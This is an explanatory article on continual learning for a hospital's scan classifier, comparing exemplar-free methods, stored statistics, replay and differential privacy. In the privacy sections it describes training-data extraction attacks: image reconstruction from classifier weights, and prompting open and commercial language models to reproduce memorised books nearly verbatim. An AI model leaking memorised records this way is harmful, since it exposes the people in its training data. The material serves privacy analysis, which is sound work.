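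### How close the methods come to replay

The same 2026 paper compares the methods on CIFAR-100, using a network trained from scratch. Each score below is the average of the accuracies, in per cent, measured after each task on all the classes so far. R-DFCIL trains on images recovered from the classifier, and DiffClass adapts a public generator to the old images. T-CIL is a replay method that stores images, and it is combined here with another method, DER.

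| Method | Carried forward from earlier tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | Old weights | 24.7 | 15.9 |
| EWC | Old weights, importance scores | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| LwF | Old weights | 30.7 | 19.9 |
| R-DFCIL | Old weights | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| DiffClass | Old weights, adapted generator | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| DREAM | Old weights, captions, feature averages | 69.7 | 68.5 |
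| T-CIL | Old weights, stored images | 56.3 | not reported |
| T-CIL with DER | Old weights, stored images | 70.0 | not reported |
| Joint training | All images | 70.5 | 71.5 |

EWC is barely better than no protection when the network isn't given the task each image came from. It gained 15 points in van de Ven's tests, but there the network was given the task and only had to choose between two classes. A doctor who submits a scan cannot say which quarter's diagnoses to choose from. Smith and colleagues found that weight penalties protect the early layers of a network quite well but leave the last layer strongly biased towards the new classes. When they combined EWC with distillation, the final accuracy was 7.3% if the probabilities of all classes had to sum to 1, and 22.7% if each class had its own yes-or-no output.

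Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the networks and training settings differ. On the same dataset with ten tasks, *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 51.8% for LwF and Honda reports 63.7%, about double the score in the table. Comparing each method with joint training in the same study is more informative. In Honda's experiments, accuracy after the tenth task was 78.7% for joint training, 49.2% for LwF and 57.9% for the altered-image method, so the best exemplar-free method finished about 21 points below joint training.

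The number of updates matters as much as the method. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal* found that LwF's final accuracy was 27.1% after 10 tasks, 15.2% after 20 and 6.0% after 40. EWC's fell from 18.5% to 3.1% over the same range. A hospital that updates its model every quarter would reach 40 updates in ten years. However, these tests add new classes with every task, and a hospital would probably not add new diagnoses with every update.

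Starting from a network pre-trained on a large public dataset narrows the gap considerably. Smith and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, graffiti and other unusual pictures in 200 classes. They added 20 classes at a time to a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs and updated only part of it. The plain L2 penalty carried forward the least from earlier training and did best of the continual methods, reaching 76.1% accuracy against 64.7% for EWC. Joint training reached 77.1%. However, the pre-training had covered the same kinds of objects, and a hospital would need a public collection of similar scans to get the same benefit.

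DREAM's score is the strongest evidence for substitutes, since it nearly equals the scores of joint training and the stronger replay method. Still, adding 10% of the real old images raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 73.2%, and adding half of them raised it to 77.8%. CIFAR-100 also shows everyday things, such as goldfish and cattle, that appear often in a public generator's training data. The generator may be much worse at producing images of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

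Comparisons with small replay buffers also understate what a hospital gives up by deleting its scans, because it could store them all. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) let every method use all past images but limited the training at each update. In one setting, 60,000 new images arrived at each of 20 steps, and each update allowed 400 rounds of training on 1,500 images. None of the more elaborate methods, including distillation, beat plain training on random samples from all the stored images.

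## Learning without old data by keeping class averages and feature statistics

The hospital can also delete its scans and keep a short numerical description of each diagnosis, without making artificial scans. An image classifier's feature extractor, which holds nearly all the weights, turns a scan into a feature vector, often of 512 or 768 numbers. The last layer turns that vector into a score for each diagnosis. Class averages, which are the mean feature vectors for each diagnosis, can replace this layer, which tends to become biased towards new classes.

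At the end of the first quarter, the engineers run every scan through the extractor, average the feature vectors of each diagnosis number by number, store the averages and delete the scans. The average, or prototype, of diagnosis *c* is

μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ f(x)

where f(x) is the feature vector of scan *x* and the sum runs over the N_c scans with that diagnosis. To classify a new scan, the hospital computes its feature vector and picks the diagnosis with the nearest average.

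Suppose each vector had only two numbers. If the "no finding" scans average (2, 1) and the bacterial pneumonia scans average (7, 6), a new scan at (5, 4) is 4.2 away from the first average and 2.8 from the second, so the classifier labels it bacterial pneumonia. When the HIV clinic's scans arrive, the engineers compute an average for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia and add it to the list. If the extractor has not changed, the old averages still represent their classes as well as before.

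### Rehearsal with artificial feature vectors

Picking the nearest average assumes that the feature vectors of every diagnosis form a round cloud of the same size. A trained last layer can learn better boundaries, but it needs examples of the old diagnoses. Prototype rehearsal supplies them by sampling random feature vectors around each stored average and labeling them with that average's diagnosis. The engineers then train the last layer on these vectors and the real ones from the new scans. They don't need images of old patients, because the last layer receives only feature vectors.

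The simplest version adds the same amount of random noise to every feature. That can go wrong if, say, the first feature varies a lot among patients with bacterial pneumonia and the second hardly varies at all, because many of the artificial vectors will then look like no real pneumonia scan. A covariance matrix avoids this. It records how much each feature varies within a diagnosis and how each pair of features varies together:

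Σ_c = 1/(N_c − 1) · Σ (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The engineers then draw the artificial vectors from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, so the vectors spread out in the same directions as the real ones.

*Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* identifies two weaknesses in this procedure. Most artificial vectors land close to the average, where the classifier makes few mistakes, and few land near the boundary with another class. Each old class also gets a handful of artificial vectors, while each new class has hundreds of real ones, so the last layer still favours the new classes. To address the first problem, the paper moves each old average less than halfway towards the nearest feature vector of a new class and uses the resulting points as examples of the old class. To address the second, it changes how much each class counts in the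 loss.

### Stale averages

The greater difficulty is that the extractor usually changes. If the engineers keep training it on the HIV clinic's scans, it will turn the same image into a different vector, a change researchers call drift. Suppose bacterial pneumonia scans used to give vectors around (7, 6) and now give vectors around (4, 8), while the new extractor puts the average for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia at (2, 8). A bacterial pneumonia scan that gives (4, 8) is then 3.6 away from the stored average for the correct diagnosis but only 2.0 from the average for the wrong one. The engineers can't recompute the stored average without the deleted scans.

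They can estimate how far it has moved, however. During the update they have both the old and the new extractor, and they can run each of the new scans through both. Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025), in *EFC++*, adjust each old average by a weighted mean of the changes they observe:

μ_c ← μ_c + Σ w_i δ_i / Σ w_i, where δ_i = f_new(x_i) − f_old(x_i)

The weight w_i is large if the old classifier treated new image *i* much as it would have treated the old average. Suppose one new scan has weight 0.9 and has moved by (−3, 2), and another has weight 0.1 and has moved by (1, 0). The correction is (−2.6, 1.8). It moves the average for bacterial pneumonia from (7, 6) to (4.4, 7.8), and the patient at (4, 8) now gets the right diagnosis.

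*Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025) fits a single matrix that turns old feature vectors into new ones, and applies it to the stored statistics. A single matrix can blur differences between classes, so the method also restricts the result for each class to the directions in which that class's old vectors varied. It gets those directions from the class's stored matrix of feature products, which is closely related to the covariance. Xu and Krawczyk train two maps while the extractor is still learning, one from old vectors to new and one back, and penalise them if applying both doesn't return the original vector. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, their method reached a final accuracy of 41.5%, against 39.8% for the method of He and colleagues.

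All of these estimates use the new scans to infer how the features of the old ones have changed, so they will be poor if the clinic's patients look quite unlike those from the general wards. Magistri and colleagues measured the resulting loss in accuracy on networks trained from scratch on 20 tasks of equal size, using prototype rehearsal for the last layer and keeping the original covariances. They compared three sets of averages: the original ones, the estimated ones, and the true ones, which they obtained by running the old images through the current extractor. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

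| Dataset | Original averages | Estimated averages | True averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 31.7 | 33.7 | 37.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 29.0 | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet-Subset (100 classes) | 39.10 | 40.86 | 49.70 |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 34.0 | 37.5 | 44.9 |

Estimating the updated averages recovered between a sixth and a half of the accuracy lost by using stale ones. On ImageNet-Subset, keeping the images just to recompute the averages would have added another 8.8 points. Using the true covariances as well added only 0.4 points more.

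Even with true class averages and covariances, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 38.6%, compared with 71.0% for joint training, so stale averages are not the main reason these methods fall short. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the extractor, which never trained on old and new classes together and may have lost the features that distinguished the old classes.

### Freezing the extractor

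If the extractor never changes, the stored class averages stay accurate, so some methods train it on the first task and then freeze it. This works only if the first task is large. Magistri and colleagues tested FeCAM, which freezes the extractor and classifies with averages and covariances, against their own method, which keeps training the extractor. When the first task held half of CIFAR-100's classes and ten small tasks followed, FeCAM reached a final accuracy of 62.1% and their method 62.2%. With ten equal tasks, FeCAM dropped to 37.6% and theirs to 47.5%. The hospital's first quarter has only two diagnoses, so an extractor trained on it alone would have learned few features useful for recognizing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

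The alternative is to start from an extractor that others have trained on a large public dataset. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) reports that medical imaging, like general computer vision, has turned to such frozen networks because they improve stability and efficiency.

However, a frozen network cannot adapt to the hospital's scans. In *PICE*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compromise by freezing a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs and inserting small trainable modules, called adapters. After each task they store an average and a covariance matrix for every disease and delete the images. When new diseases arrive, they run the new images through each earlier set of adapters and draw artificial vectors for the old diseases from the stored statistics. If a classifier cannot easily tell the real vectors from the artificial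 ones, they reuse the old adapters. Otherwise they train a new set for the deeper layers and leave the old set unchanged, so the old averages remain valid. On Skin8, a set of skin images, the method kept 71.1% accuracy on earlier diseases and beat the best previous method by 7.6% on new ones.

### Classifiers made of running sums

With a frozen extractor, the hospital can do better than picking the nearest average. The averages of different classes tend to resemble one another. Every chest scan shows ribs, for example, so a feature that responds to ribs will be high in the average of every diagnosis and does nothing to separate them. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, correct for such shared patterns with a table called the Gram matrix, which adds up the products of every pair of features over all images so far, whatever their class:

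G = Σ f fᵀ

A scan with the vector (5, 4) adds 25, 20, 20 and 16 to its four entries. The engineers also keep *c_y*, the sum of the feature vectors in each class *y*. The score of a new image with feature vector *f* is

s_y = fᵀ G⁻¹ c_y

and the class with the highest score wins. Multiplying by the inverse of *G* discounts the patterns that all classes share. On the training images of ImageNet-R, this raised accuracy from 64% to 75%, compared with picking the class whose average points in the most similar direction.

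The formula solves a least-squares problem. It gives the weights that bring the images' scores as close as possible, in total squared error, to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In practice, McDonnell and colleagues add a small number λ to the diagonal of *G* before inverting it, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

Because *G* and *c_y* are sums, the hospital can update them without its old scans. Suppose there is one feature and the classifier scores only bacterial pneumonia. The first quarter has a healthy scan with feature value 1 and a pneumonia scan with value 3. Then *G* = 1² + 3² = 10 and *c* = 3, so the weight is 3/10 = 0.3. The second quarter brings two scans without bacterial pneumonia, with values 2 and 1. They add 5 to *G* and nothing to *c*, so the weight becomes 3/15 = 0.2. Fitting all four scans at once also gives exactly 0.2. The result doesn't depend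 on the order of the scans, or on whether the hospital deletes the first two before the others arrive.

RanPAC strengthens this classifier in two ways. It trains a few added parameters on the first task only, and it passes each 768-number vector through a fixed random matrix and a simple nonlinear function to get 10,000 numbers. The longer vectors capture combinations of features, which makes the classes easier to separate. McDonnell and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with a pre-trained network:

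- On CIFAR-100, the class averages alone gave 83.4%, RanPAC gave 92.2%, and joint training of the whole network gave 93.8%.
- On a set of car photographs, the figures were 37.7%, 77.5% and 86.9%. Adding just the Gram matrix to the averages had already raised accuracy to 62.2%.

RanPAC comes much closer to joint training than the methods that train an extractor from scratch, but the comparison is uneven because its network was pretrained on millions of public photographs. McDonnell and colleagues write that the approach depends completely on a good general extractor. It also needs enough numerical precision to invert a very large matrix. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) replaces the purely random projection matrix with a guided one, partly to make this inversion more stable.

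### Updating the solution instead of the sums

A related group of methods, usually called analytic learning, stores the solution and updates it directly. *ACIL* (2022) introduced the approach to class-incremental learning. The engineers keep the current weights *W* and the matrix R = (G + λI)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When new images arrive with feature vectors *Z* (one per row) and labels *Y*, the update is

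R_new = (R⁻¹ + ZᵀZ)⁻¹

W_new = R_new (R⁻¹W + ZᵀY)

In the example with one feature and λ = 0, the hospital would keep R = 0.1 and W = 0.3. The new scans have ZᵀZ = 5 and ZᵀY = 0, so R_new is 1/15 and W_new is (10 × 0.3)/15 = 0.2, as before. Dividing 1 by R gives back the old ZᵀZ of 10, and multiplying that by W gives back the old ZᵀY of 3. Someone who holds R and W can therefore work out C, the table of all the class sums, even if the hospital didn't store it separately.

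*ACIL* reports results identical to those of joint learning and calls this "absolute memorization". The term refers to how completely the classifier retains earlier tasks, not to storing individual images. The results are identical only when joint learning also fits just the last layer to fixed feature vectors. Retraining the whole network on all the data can still do better, as it does on the car photographs.

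In *AL-GNN*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same recursion to networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other, and state this condition explicitly. They train the extractor on the first half of the classes, freeze it, and add the others one at a time. In their tests, the items and their links stayed available throughout, and only the labels arrived in stages. The results show that the classifier can learn without going back to old labelled examples, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn after the data are gone.

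### How much space the statistics take

Researchers often present such statistics as the private alternative to a replay buffer. Magistri and colleagues call prototypes "an efficient and privacy-preserving way to mitigate forgetting", and *ACIL* argues that storing no old samples avoids a breach of privacy. Calculations don't support the idea that a summary is safer because it has room for less information.

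A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes 3,072 bytes. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with one byte for each of its three colour values, also takes 3,072 bytes. So for CIFAR-100, one class average needs exactly as much space as one image:

| What the system keeps | Numbers or images | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of 100 classes | 76,800 numbers | 0.3 MB |
| One covariance matrix for all classes | 589,824 numbers | 2.4 MB |
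| Replay buffer | 2,000 images | 6 MB |
| All training data | 50,000 images | 154 MB |
| One covariance matrix per class | 58,982,400 numbers | 236 MB |
| RanPAC's Gram matrix | 100,000,000 numbers | 400 MB |

The class averages take up very little space, but a full set of covariance matrices takes up about 38 times as much as the replay buffer and more than the entire training set. Because each matrix is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but the set still takes up 118 MB. *AnaCP* (2025) draws its artificial vectors from the class averages and a single covariance matrix that all classes share, so its covariance storage does not grow with the number of classes.

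With larger images, the replay buffer can take more space than the statistics. If the 2,000 stored images were uncompressed scans of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels at two bytes each, the buffer would take 16 GB, about 68 times as much as the 100 covariance matrices. The statistics would stay the same size because they don't depend on image resolution.

The number of patients each stored statistic summarizes matters more than the size of the file, which doesn't show how much an intruder could learn. In an average of 5,000 scans, one per patient, each patient's feature vector contributes one five-thousandth of the result. If only one patient has a diagnosis, the average is that patient's feature vector, and the sample covariance is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

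A "prototype" may not be an average, either. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* adds noise to the class averages that hospitals share, but each hospital also keeps several prototypes per diagnosis for its own use. The method sorts the feature vectors into clusters and stores either the centre of each cluster or the nearest real example. With the second option, each prototype would be the feature vector of one patient's scan, stored with its diagnosis, the classifier's output for it and the task it came from.

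## The case for keeping past data

Most exemplar-free work rests on the claims that old records cost too much to store and that storing them endangers privacy. Prabhu and colleagues, whose tests favoured simply training on random samples of all past data, reject both claims. Verwimp and colleagues, who wrote their paper after a 2023 seminar on continual learning, also reject them and add that the people who run a model often need its old data to repair it. These arguments are independent and differ considerably in strength.

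### Storage and computation

Storing a dataset can cost far less than training on it. Prabhu and colleagues put the monthly cost of storing CLEAR, a benchmark dataset for continual learning, at 2 cents in one place and at no more than 6 cents in another, while one training run on it costs about $100. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of over a million photographs, costs 66 cents a month to store and $500 to train on. Verwimp and colleagues point out that storing it for 63 years would therefore cost as much as one run. In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) make the same comparison for CLOC, a set of 39 million photographs. Storing it would have cost $350 million in 1987 and cost $83 in 2017, while training on it costs over $2,000.

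Storage would also be cheap for the hospital. If it adds 5,000 scans of 8 MB each every quarter, it pays about 80 cents a month after the first quarter and $32 a month after ten years. The gap between storage and training costs narrows when training is short. On one of Prabhu and colleagues' benchmarks, 580,000 photographs of landmarks, the tight training budget costs $10 and storage costs $2 a month, so six months of storage cost more than the training. Even so, these sums are too small to justify deleting patients' scans.

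Storage space is a weak reason to delete old training data on a server. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a buffer of about 3 MB for 15 language tasks, though it also notes that "privacy-constrained deployments cannot store raw examples". The case for deletion on a server therefore rests on privacy alone. Storage can still matter on small devices. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) considers smartwatches and fitness bands, where a buffer of 500 motion recordings may take up too much memory.

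The privacy argument against keeping old data has to outweigh a real gain in accuracy. Prabhu and colleagues found that the advantage of simple replay of stored data grew as they cut the computing budget, and held whether the data arrived in 20 steps or 200. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that a learner which optimally avoids forgetting needs perfect memory of the past, and must in general solve problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls replay "perhaps necessary" for large and complex problems. The classifiers made of running sums can do without old data only because they freeze the feature extractor.

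### Choosing which records to delete

A privacy rule requires particular records to be deleted, such as those of patients who withdraw consent or those older than a year. A replay buffer, by contrast, keeps records because they help training. Suppose the hospital has 20,000 scans and a buffer of 500. The training procedure discards 19,500 scans, many from patients who would let the hospital keep them, and it may keep the scan of a patient who has withdrawn consent. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with small buffers already break the privacy rule that supposedly justifies them. They think the law and the organisation's privacy policy should determine which records are deleted, not the learning algorithm.

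The argument holds for small buffers but not for exemplar-free methods, which keep no records and so don't select any. The choice of algorithm also affects what a privacy policy can allow, because under the usual retention rule, how long the hospital may keep its scans depends on how well it can manage without them.

Several later papers still give privacy as a reason not to store old data, without addressing this objection. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) lists the possibility that storing raw samples may violate the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a fundamental limitation of replay. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library that compares methods by the total megabytes they store, attributes "significant privacy advantages" to methods that keep copies of models, because they retain no data. This assumes that the copies reveal little about the people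 in the old data.

### Images inside a classifier's weights

Both 2023 papers dispute this assumption and cite the same experiment. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues trained a small network to tell vehicles from animals on 500 CIFAR-10 images, then recovered some of those images from the weights alone.

The method relies on a theorem about what happens when training continues long after a network classifies everything correctly. For certain simple networks, the weights settle into a fixed relationship with the training data:

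θ = Σ λ_i · y_i · ∇Φ(θ; x_i)

Here θ is the list of weights, x_i is a training image, y_i is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and Φ is the network's output. The gradient ∇Φ gives how much the output would change with each weight. If the network had no hidden layers, the gradient would be the image itself, so the weights would be a weighted sum of training images. The coefficient λ_i is zero except for images on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently.

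The attacker knows θ and searches for images and coefficients that make the two sides of the equation match. Each weight gives one equation. The network had about 4.1 million weights, while 500 images of 3,072 numbers each have only about 1.5 million unknowns, so the weights could in principle determine the images. Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with 1,000 candidate images each. Dozens of the candidates were slightly noisy copies of real training images. The older attack from which DeepInversion descends produced only blurry images typical of each class.

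The reconstructions by Haim and colleagues prove that some training images can remain in the weights after the images are deleted, but they are weak evidence about the hospital. Haim and colleagues picked out the good copies by comparing all the candidates with the real images, which an attacker wouldn't have, although a person can often tell a picture from noise. They trained for a million passes over the data. Adding training images made reconstruction harder, and they left convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, to future work. They also could not guarantee that the equations have only one solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), a theoretical re-examination of the attack, treats any set of inputs that satisfies the equations, including the real training set, as a possible answer.

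Progress since then has been modest. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes and to datasets ten times larger. *ImpMIA* (2025) still described such attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks, though one version works on a classifier built over a frozen extractor. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most* (2026) found that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, affects how much leaks, but it reports reconstructions on 500 handwritten digits.

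Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations helps estimate how far the hospital is from these conditions. If its engineers shrink each scan to 224 × 224 pixels, 5,000 scans contain about 251 million unknowns, while ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights, each supplying one equation. A specialist clinic with 300 scans would have only 15 million unknowns. The comparison is rough, because only scans on the margin matter and an attacker who knows what chest scans look like has less to work out, but it suggests that small datasets are at greater risk. The scans on the margin are also the unusual ones, so the man with the old rib fractures may well be among them.

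### Books inside language models

Language models provide better evidence because they produce text that researchers can compare with the training data. In the standard test, researchers give a model the first half of a 100-token passage (tokens are words or pieces of words) and check whether it continues with the second half word for word. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate the probability of that continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, the continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%, so even a low probability can be a sign of memorisation.

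Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran such tests on 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But the share varied widely between books. Passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the first Harry Potter novel and 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, the researchers got the model to write out the whole book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1.

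A model can also continue a passage correctly by guessing, so a fair test needs text it has never seen for comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 written after training ended. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. With 10-token continuations, the figures were 7.54% and 1.84%, so guessing could explain about a quarter of the apparent leaks.

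A model can memorise more text than an attacker can extract from it. Llama 3.1 70B assigned 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything in a later novel by the same author, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book. For the rest, the probabilities can be so low that the attacker would run out of time. But someone who already has a passage and the model's weights can calculate the passage's probability and learn that the model trained on it, which is called membership inference.

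Exact matching misses some leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes passages that a model would never reproduce exactly but would reproduce more than 80% of the time with a few small changes. Leaking a patient's notes with one word changed is as bad as leaking the original.

Attackers don't always need the weights either. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models through their ordinary paid interfaces (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word for $2.44, and Grok 3 produced 70.3% for $8.16. The researchers didn't have to get around an initial refusal from either model. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

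The Harry Potter figures are a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary patient record. Long extracts from famous books appear all over the internet, so a model trains on them many times, while a patient's notes may appear once. The Wikipedia and *Sandman Slim* figures are probably a better guide. However, hospital notes can contain repeated text when staff copy it from one visit to the next.

### A leaky model and a stolen store

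Prabhu and colleagues argue that limiting how much past data is stored doesn't achieve its privacy goal if the trained model still holds sensitive information. Verwimp and colleagues likewise say that deleting data alone doesn't solve the privacy problem. Both are right, but deletion can still reduce the risk substantially, because a model can leak far less than a store of records does.

| What the attacker has | Data that the attacker is after | What comes out |
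|---|---|---|
| The stolen store | Any number of records | Every record in full |
| A small classifier's weights | 500 photographs | Dozens of noisy copies among 100,000 candidates |
| OLMo 2 32B and the first half of each passage | 5,000 Wikipedia passages | 0.74% of the second halves |
| Llama 3.1 70B and a few opening words | One very famous novel | Nearly all of it |
| Paid access to Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same novel | 76.8% of it |

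If a model leaked the notes of 5,000 patients at OLMo's rate, an attacker who already had the first half of each note would recover parts of 37 patients' notes. A thief who stole the stored data would have the complete notes of all 5,000 patients.

Keeping the data also leaves patients exposed to both theft of the data and leaks from the model. Suppose a hospital releases its model to the public, somebody is certain to attack it, and it leaks part of 37 patients' notes. Suppose also that the stored notes have a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, which adds 50 expected exposures. A hospital that keeps its notes would then expect about 87 exposures in the year, and one that deletes them would expect 37. If the chance of theft is 0.1%, the figures are 42 and 37, and deletion helps little. These numbers are invented apart from the leak rate, but they show that the case for keeping the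 data depends on the store being very secure or the model leaking a great deal.

A hospital normally keeps its scans in a medical archive for patients' own care, so deleting the training copy still leaves the archive as a target. The case for deletion is stronger for a company that collected the data only to train a model. *Gated Adaptation*, which is about devices that record their wearers' movements, answers the 2023 argument most directly: "every retained window is fully reconstructable motion data".

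### Forgetting a patient and forgetting a disease

Prabhu and colleagues raise a more radical objection in their conference slides, writing that "Privacy needs Forgetting" and that this is incompatible with continual learning. If a model protects people only by forgetting their data, a method that prevents forgetting harms privacy even when it stores no data.

The objection confuses forgetting how to recognise a disease with forgetting a particular patient's scan. Continual learning aims to keep the classifier accurate on *new* scans of bacterial pneumonia. Privacy requires that no single patient's scan has much effect on how the classifier behaves. A classifier could lose the extra confidence it gained by training on the scan of the man with the rib fractures and still recognise healthy lungs in thousands of other patients. The two aims conflict only where accuracy depends on memorising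 unusual cases, as it may for a disease with very few patients.

Some methods aim to remember individual examples. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues store a feature vector and a label for every past image, and classify a new image by a vote among the closest stored vectors. The method beat its competitors by more than 20% in accuracy on two large datasets. They present its ability to never forget the correct label of an image it has seen as an advantage. But a system that reliably answers correctly on old records and less reliably on new ones is an easy target for membership attacks.

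### Repairing and checking a model

The most practical reason to keep data is to correct mistakes in the model. Verwimp and colleagues note that models often learn shortcuts and that their training data go out of date. Suppose the wards' sickest patients were scanned on a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner, and the classifier learned to associate the mark with pneumonia. Engineers who had the old scans could find the cause, cover the marks and retrain. Otherwise, they might see only that the classifier does badly on scans from other machines. Radiologists also need the old scans to correct wrong labels. A request to remove one patient's data from the model may also require retraining on everyone else's records.

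Old records are also useful for checking privacy. The hospital needs the scan of the man with the fractures to measure how much its classifier reveals about him. It can run this test before deleting the scan, but it can't repeat the test on the classifier it releases a year later.

Verwimp and colleagues do not claim that every system should store everything. They accept that a device in someone's home may have to learn locally, and they cite a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images from inside homes, some of them sensitive, to its maker for labelling and training. The hospital could also meet many of these needs with a much smaller store. Scans from patients who have agreed to long-term use would let it test each new release for forgetting and shortcuts, but not retrain the classifier on all its past training data.

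## The case for a mathematical guarantee on everything kept

Whether the hospital keeps its scans or deletes them, it still has a model, and nobody can tell in advance how much that model reveals about any one patient. People who hold a third view want the hospital to prove a limit on what each item it keeps reveals. Ted, who runs a privacy consultancy, argues for this view in *Five things privacy experts know about AI*. He lists the usual precautions, such as removing names, deleting duplicates and filtering a model's answers, and says researchers keep finding ways around them. He writes that "we know exactly one robust method" against memorisation, and that it is differential privacy.

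Tobaben and colleagues apply this standard to continual learning. Everything the hospital derives from patients and carries into the next quarter has to be differentially private. Original scans can't meet that standard, so the hospital has to delete the replay buffer. Tobaben and colleagues therefore agree with people who want to delete records, but also with critics who say deletion is not enough.

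### How differential privacy limits an attacker

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and the procedure must involve some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The allowance for rare failures, δ, is a small number such as 10⁻⁵. Either dataset may be the one with the extra record, so the limit applies in both directions.

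Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to call a certain patient a member. The formula then caps the share of members the attacker finds at e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds at most 0.27% of members, plus δ. LiRA found 8.4% at the same false-alarm rate on an ordinary classifier. The cap holds however much the attacker knows about the other patients, and it covers attacks not yet invented.

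The man with the old rib fractures would benefit directly from this guarantee. Without his scan, the classifier gave the wrong labels a combined probability of 0.40. With ε = 1, adding his scan can reduce that probability, averaged over the randomness in training, by a factor of at most 2.72. The classifier's average confidence in the correct label could therefore rise to about 0.85 at most. A rise to 0.99 would need an ε of at least 3.7.

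### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a network privately is called DP-SGD. At each step, the engineers compute the gradient of every scan in the batch separately and shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. They then add up the gradients, add random noise and divide by the batch size B:

g̃ = (Σ g_i + noise) / B, where the noise on each weight has standard deviation σC

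If the clipping limit C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping limits how much one unusual scan can change the weights, and the noise hides the change that remains. The noise added to the sum is the same size for a batch of 50 scans as for 1,000, so it distorts the update less in a large batch. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and batches of about a thousand records or more. A specialist clinic with 300 scans would have too few to fill one batch.

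Every step that uses a record adds to its possible leakage. The rules for working out the total are called composition:

- If the same record enters T computations, each with guarantee (ε, δ), the total is at worst (Tε, Tδ). More careful accounting often gives a smaller total.
- If each record enters only one of the computations, the total stays at (ε, δ).
- Further calculations on a protected result cost nothing, as long as they don't go back to the records.

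Because of the last rule, ε in the earlier example would stay at 0.85 for a record that the hospital deleted after its own task.

### One patient in one quarter

Tobaben and colleagues compare two histories of the hospital that differ by one record in any one quarter. The limit must hold for all the releases together, so it also covers an observer who compares the March and June versions. If each patient's data appear in only one quarter, the overall limit stays at ε no matter how many quarters follow.

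Strictly, this definition covers only what the hospital releases, so the hospital could keep unprotected scans and still satisfy it, as long as nobody ever saw them. Tobaben and colleagues reject that arrangement because data kept for years can leak by accident and because data protection law limits storage. By their count, three earlier private methods, including the one by Desai and colleagues, protected the weights but kept original records in a buffer.

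The earlier formula for replay gave an ε of about 24.4 for a record from the first of 17 tasks. Desai and colleagues' method reads only one randomly chosen block of the buffer at a time, and they calculate an ε of 0.85 + 1.47 = 2.32, however many tasks follow. That looks optimistic, because training could draw on the same block again in any later task. When Tobaben and colleagues rebuilt the method, they counted the privacy loss from reading the buffer in every task after the first.

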